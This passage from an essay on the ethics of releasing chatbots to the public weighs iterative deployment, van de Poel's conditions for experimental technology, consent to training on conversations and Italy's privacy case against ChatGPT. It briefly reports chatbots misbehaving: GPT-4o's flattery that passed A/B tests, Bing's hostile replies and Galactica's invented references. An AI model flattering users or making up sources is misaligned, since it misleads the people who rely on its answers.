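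OpenAI used one of these exceptions for GPT-6 Astra, which went first to organizations in the Daybreak Access program, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### What the argument assumes

Early releases make later ones safer only if somebody notices the failures, the developer can reverse them, and it acts on what it learns. People may not notice a failure they enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which looked like an improvement in OpenAI's A/B test. Meta couldn't recall Llama after somebody leaked it. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot even though a user in India had already posted on the company's forum about the chatbot's hostile behavior.

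Withdrawing a model also doesn't reverse what people did because of it. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but that wouldn't give a job back to someone who had resigned on the new version's advice.

OpenAI's argument is also unclear about whether capability, audience or both should grow gradually. ChatGPT was a small step in capability, but its audience grew from about 50 friends and relatives to a million people in five days, far more than the small user base OpenAI had recommended that March.

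A developer can find most of the common faults with far fewer than a million users. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 30,000 people has about a 95% chance of including someone who encounters it, and on average three people will. If the developer opens the system to a million people at once, about 100 will encounter the same fault. Finding rarer faults takes more users, but the developer can add them in stages and fix the faults it has found before each stage.

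The stakes have also risen since 2023. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its influence has grown greatly in the past few years. A mistake in a product with hundreds of millions of users is no longer a small, early failure, even if more capable models are still to come.

### Do early releases hurry rivals?

In *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report for CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner argue that a release can affect safety at companies not involved in it. Toner was then on OpenAI's board, so she was publicly criticizing a company she helped oversee.

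Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote a report about costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it doesn't keep its word. A company gives better evidence that it cares about safety by accepting a loss than by saying it cares. The researchers praised the detailed system card for GPT-4 but argued that ChatGPT had overshadowed it by creating a sense of urgency at other companies. Google, for instance, created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster.

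They contrasted this with Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back until another company had a similar product. They classed the delay as an installment cost, which a company keeps paying over time and can't recover. By their standard, a label such as "research preview" is a weak signal of caution because using it costs a company almost nothing.

The timing supports their account of Google. The company had kept LaMDA away from the general public since 2021, but it announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch and later overruled staff who thought Bard wasn't ready. It's harder to say what would have happened if OpenAI had waited. Some of its employees had wanted to launch ChatGPT because they feared a competitor would go first, so the race had already started. Another company might have released a popular chatbot a few months later, with much the same effect.

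A company that holds back a release can delay its own contribution to a race, but it can do little to slow its competitors. Anthropic also didn't hold back for long. It began offering Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

Better testing doesn't answer this objection. A chatbot with no serious faults would probably put more pressure on competitors than a bad one, because more people would want it. In a 2023 statement, OpenAI named "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might make it change course, but it didn't explain how anyone would know when that point had come.

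### Are users subjects of an experiment?

Labs' own researchers describe public releases as a way to do research. Behrooz and colleagues list the usual goals of opening a chatbot to the public, including collecting conversations, finding safety failures and running better experiments. They also mention showing off a new model.

Participants in a paid study of BlenderBot 3 signed consent forms first, whereas members of the public who tried the chatbot only had to accept Meta's terms. In the United States, the main federal rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, mostly apply to research that the government conducts or funds. A company can therefore usually open a demo without asking an ethics board for approval.

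The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) that introducing any sufficiently new technology is a social experiment. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits. That definition covers Google Glass but not a new bridge of a familiar design. Astra probably qualifies too, by Altman's own description. Shortly before its release, he wrote in a post that "no one fully understands the consequences" of AI becoming so capable (quoted in TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*).

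Van de Poel agrees with much of the case for iterative deployment. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, its makers can change it easily but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, people may depend on it so heavily that it is hard to change. Trying harder to predict the effects helps only up to a point, so van de Poel favors introducing a technology gradually and learning from what happens. Unlike OpenAI, he sets out detailed conditions for doing this ethically.

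He doesn't think informed consent is enough, or even possible in many cases. A developer can't identify everyone a technology may affect. Even if it could, requiring each person's consent would let one person block something that benefits everyone else. It also can't tell people about risks that nobody has discovered yet.

Van de Poel instead began with four principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating them justly. He used them to sort the requirements in the Common Rule and two international codes for research on people, then adapted those requirements into 16 conditions for technology. The table applies these conditions to ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

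| Principle | Condition | ChatGPT at its launch |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn the risks | Doubtful, since OpenAI could have run a larger closed trial |
| Avoiding harm | 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | OpenAI collected fault reports, but Italy's regulator objected to its handling of data |
| Avoiding harm | 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | OpenAI could change or close it, and began updates within weeks |
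| Avoiding harm | 4. Reasonable containment of risks | Training to refuse some requests and a safety classifier, both imperfect |
| Avoiding harm | 5. Deliberate scaling up | Open to the general public at once |
| Avoiding harm | 6. Flexibility, without lock-in | Easy to change at first, harder once customers relied on it |
| Avoiding harm | 7. No damage to society's resilience | Hard to judge |
| Doing good | 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Yes |
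| Doing good | 9. Clear responsibilities | Doubtful, since OpenAI's board had no advance notice |
| Autonomy | 10. Information for subjects | A public list of known faults, which bystanders had little reason to read |
| Autonomy | 11. Approval by a democratically legitimate body | None |
| Autonomy | 12. Influence over the experiment | Users could report faults but had no say in whether it continued |
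| Autonomy | 13. Freedom to withdraw | Easy for users, not for people affected by others' use |
| Justice | 14. Protection of vulnerable people | No adequate age checks, according to Italy's regulator |
| Justice | 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Mixed, since some people faced risks without using it |
| Justice | 16. Reversal of harm, or compensation | No general arrangement for compensation |

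Van de Poel means these conditions to guide an argument and warns against using them as a checklist. Each is a duty that a stronger moral reason can override, so ChatGPT's poor record on several of them doesn't prove that the launch was wrong. But some of the conditions would have been easy to meet. OpenAI could have limited new accounts with a waiting list, as it had for GPT-3. That would have slowed the growth in users and let the company learn more about the risks before millions of people faced them.

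OpenAI could also have made responsibilities clearer by telling its board about ChatGPT, since a board can't decide when to stop an experiment it doesn't know about. Toner later said that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

### Should a government approve releases?

Democratic approval is the hardest of van de Poel's conditions to apply. In 2022 no public body was responsible for approving chatbots, so requiring approval for every demo would have blocked harmless ones along with risky ones. It would make little sense for a legislature to have to approve a one-day demo of a chatbot that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge. A more reasonable rule would require approval only for systems that could do serious harm.

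In 2026, OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but the US federal government asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. Altman called the request "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the Trump administration had agreed to a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, regards this as formalizing government approval for the release of frontier models.

An elected government has a much better claim than a company to speak for bystanders, but the public can't see how officials made the decision. Aya Ibrahim notes in AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that neither the government's framework nor its evaluations are public, so outsiders "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance" of the tests that companies have to meet. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) raises the same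 problem about OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable. Secret approval meets van de Poel's condition only in part, because voters can't hold officials responsible for a judgment they know nothing about.

### What counts as consent to use a conversation?

People who agree to talk to a chatbot haven't necessarily agreed to let its maker train on what they say. In an opt-in release such as WildChat, researchers collect conversations only from people who have said yes, while under an opt-out policy, a company uses conversations unless people say no. BlenderBot 3's pre-ticked box fell between the two, because it showed users the choice but treated leaving the box ticked as agreement.

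By late 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all trained on consumers' chatbot conversations by default, in some form, with a setting to refuse. They didn't train on business customers' conversations by default. The difference probably reflects bargaining power, since a large company can take its business elsewhere and has lawyers to read the terms.

Defaults matter because many people never change their settings. Someone who visits a research website has some reason to think about research, but a person who asks ChatGPT about a rash may not think about training at all. Changing the setting later usually affects only future use, and deleting a conversation doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

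However, strict consent rules can weaken safety research, because people who volunteer their conversations may differ from those who don't. OpenAI's deployment simulations depend on conversations from people who let the company use their data. If only enthusiasts agreed, the forecasts would become less reliable for everyone else. A company could reduce this conflict by asking for separate permission to use conversations for measuring a model's faults and for training. Some people would presumably agree to the first use and refuse the second.

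Neither arrangement gets permission from other people whom a user mentions, which was also a problem with Lee Luda.

### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Italy made the first serious attempt to apply European privacy law to ChatGPT. After a data breach on March 20, 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante suspended the ban in April and ordered changes. OpenAI agreed to make its privacy policy more visible and to give people in the European Union a form for refusing to let it train on their personal data, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. Users in Europe did not have this right of refusal during the original preview.

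In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante concluded that OpenAI:

- hadn't notified it of the breach
- hadn't shown that it identified a legal basis for training its models before it began
- hadn't explained its use of data clearly enough
- had no system for checking users' ages
- hadn't carried out the information campaign ordered in 2023.

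European law allows companies to use personal data on several legal grounds, including consent. The Garante's complaint about training was that OpenAI hadn't shown it had settled on any of these grounds before it started.

The alleged violations went back to November 30, 2022, the day the research preview opened. In court, OpenAI described the launch as a preview meant to gather feedback from a varied group of users. That description might affect what users expect, but the Garante still applied the ordinary rules.

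The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, because the Garante no longer had authority over the case. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a company with a base in one member state deals mainly with that state's regulator. Ireland's regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on February 15, 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante formally opened proceedings for a fine and more than eight months before it imposed one.

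The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, and said it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The court found no legal basis for dividing the case this way. It relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators. The opinion said that a pending case moves with the company's base until a regulator has made a final decision. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

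The court decided only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. It never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga emphasized in comments reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The judgment therefore removes the fine and the order for a campaign but doesn't clear OpenAI of the violations. The Garante had already taken its decision off its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

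More than three years after the launch, Italy's case had produced no court ruling on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training ChatGPT. It is hard to rely on privacy law to protect a demo's users when a fast-growing company can finish its experiment long before the legal questions are settled.

### How supporters of open releases reply

Supporters can answer that people know what they are using. In June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published joint principles in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models*, including one to publicly disclose what they learned about safety and misuse. Disclosure gives users a real choice if it comes before they rely on the system, and it lets other developers avoid the same mistakes. It does less for bystanders, who may never learn that a chatbot wrote what they are reading.

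Letting people opt out of having their conversations used for training partly addresses the complaint about data, but not the one about risk, because someone who opts out can still get dangerous advice from the chatbot.

Supporters can also point out that users benefit immediately, since all of them get the chatbot, whereas a volunteer in a medical trial may get a placebo. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that many people should share in AI's power and benefits. It compares AI with cars, which became broadly beneficial because societies built protections around them, such as seatbelts. The comparison is fair, but it also illustrates the objection, because seatbelts took decades to become common and have never protected pedestrians.

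The loss of outside scrutiny is a more serious problem for critics. When a system stays closed, the public has to trust whatever its developer chooses to report. Because Meta let scientists try Galactica, they could show that it invented references. If companies and governments are testing harmful capabilities in private, Ibrahim says, "we wouldn't know".

Outside scrutiny doesn't require public access. Michael Black needed access to Galactica to find its errors, but Meta could have given him that without releasing the model to everyone. Independent researchers could do much of this work in a restricted release, provided the developer couldn't choose only friendly researchers or remove those who published unfavorable findings. Without that guarantee, the case for public release is stronger.

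### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

The two sides disagree partly about facts. OpenAI's argument depends on each model being similar enough to the next for lessons to carry over, and the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that they don't always. People also disagree about how many faults a well-designed closed trial would find, and about how much sooner competitors release their systems when one company goes first. Better records could narrow the disagreement about closed trials. The effect on competitors is harder to settle, because nobody can observe what they would have done if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT in 2022.

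Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose an open release would injure ten people this year but teach its developer enough to prevent 100 injuries later. Somebody who cares only about the total number of injuries would approve. Somebody who puts more weight on autonomy and justice would ask whether those ten people had agreed to the risk, whether they would share in the benefits and who would compensate them. Under van de Poel's conditions, the release could be acceptable, but not solely because it would prevent more injuries than it caused.

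People also disagree about who should decide whether to run these tests. Altman wrote in April that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny" and promised that it would learn quickly and correct its course. Under that approach, the company is free to act first and answer criticism afterwards. Van de Poel wants a legitimate public body to approve an experiment before it starts, and wants the people it affects to have some say in when it stops.
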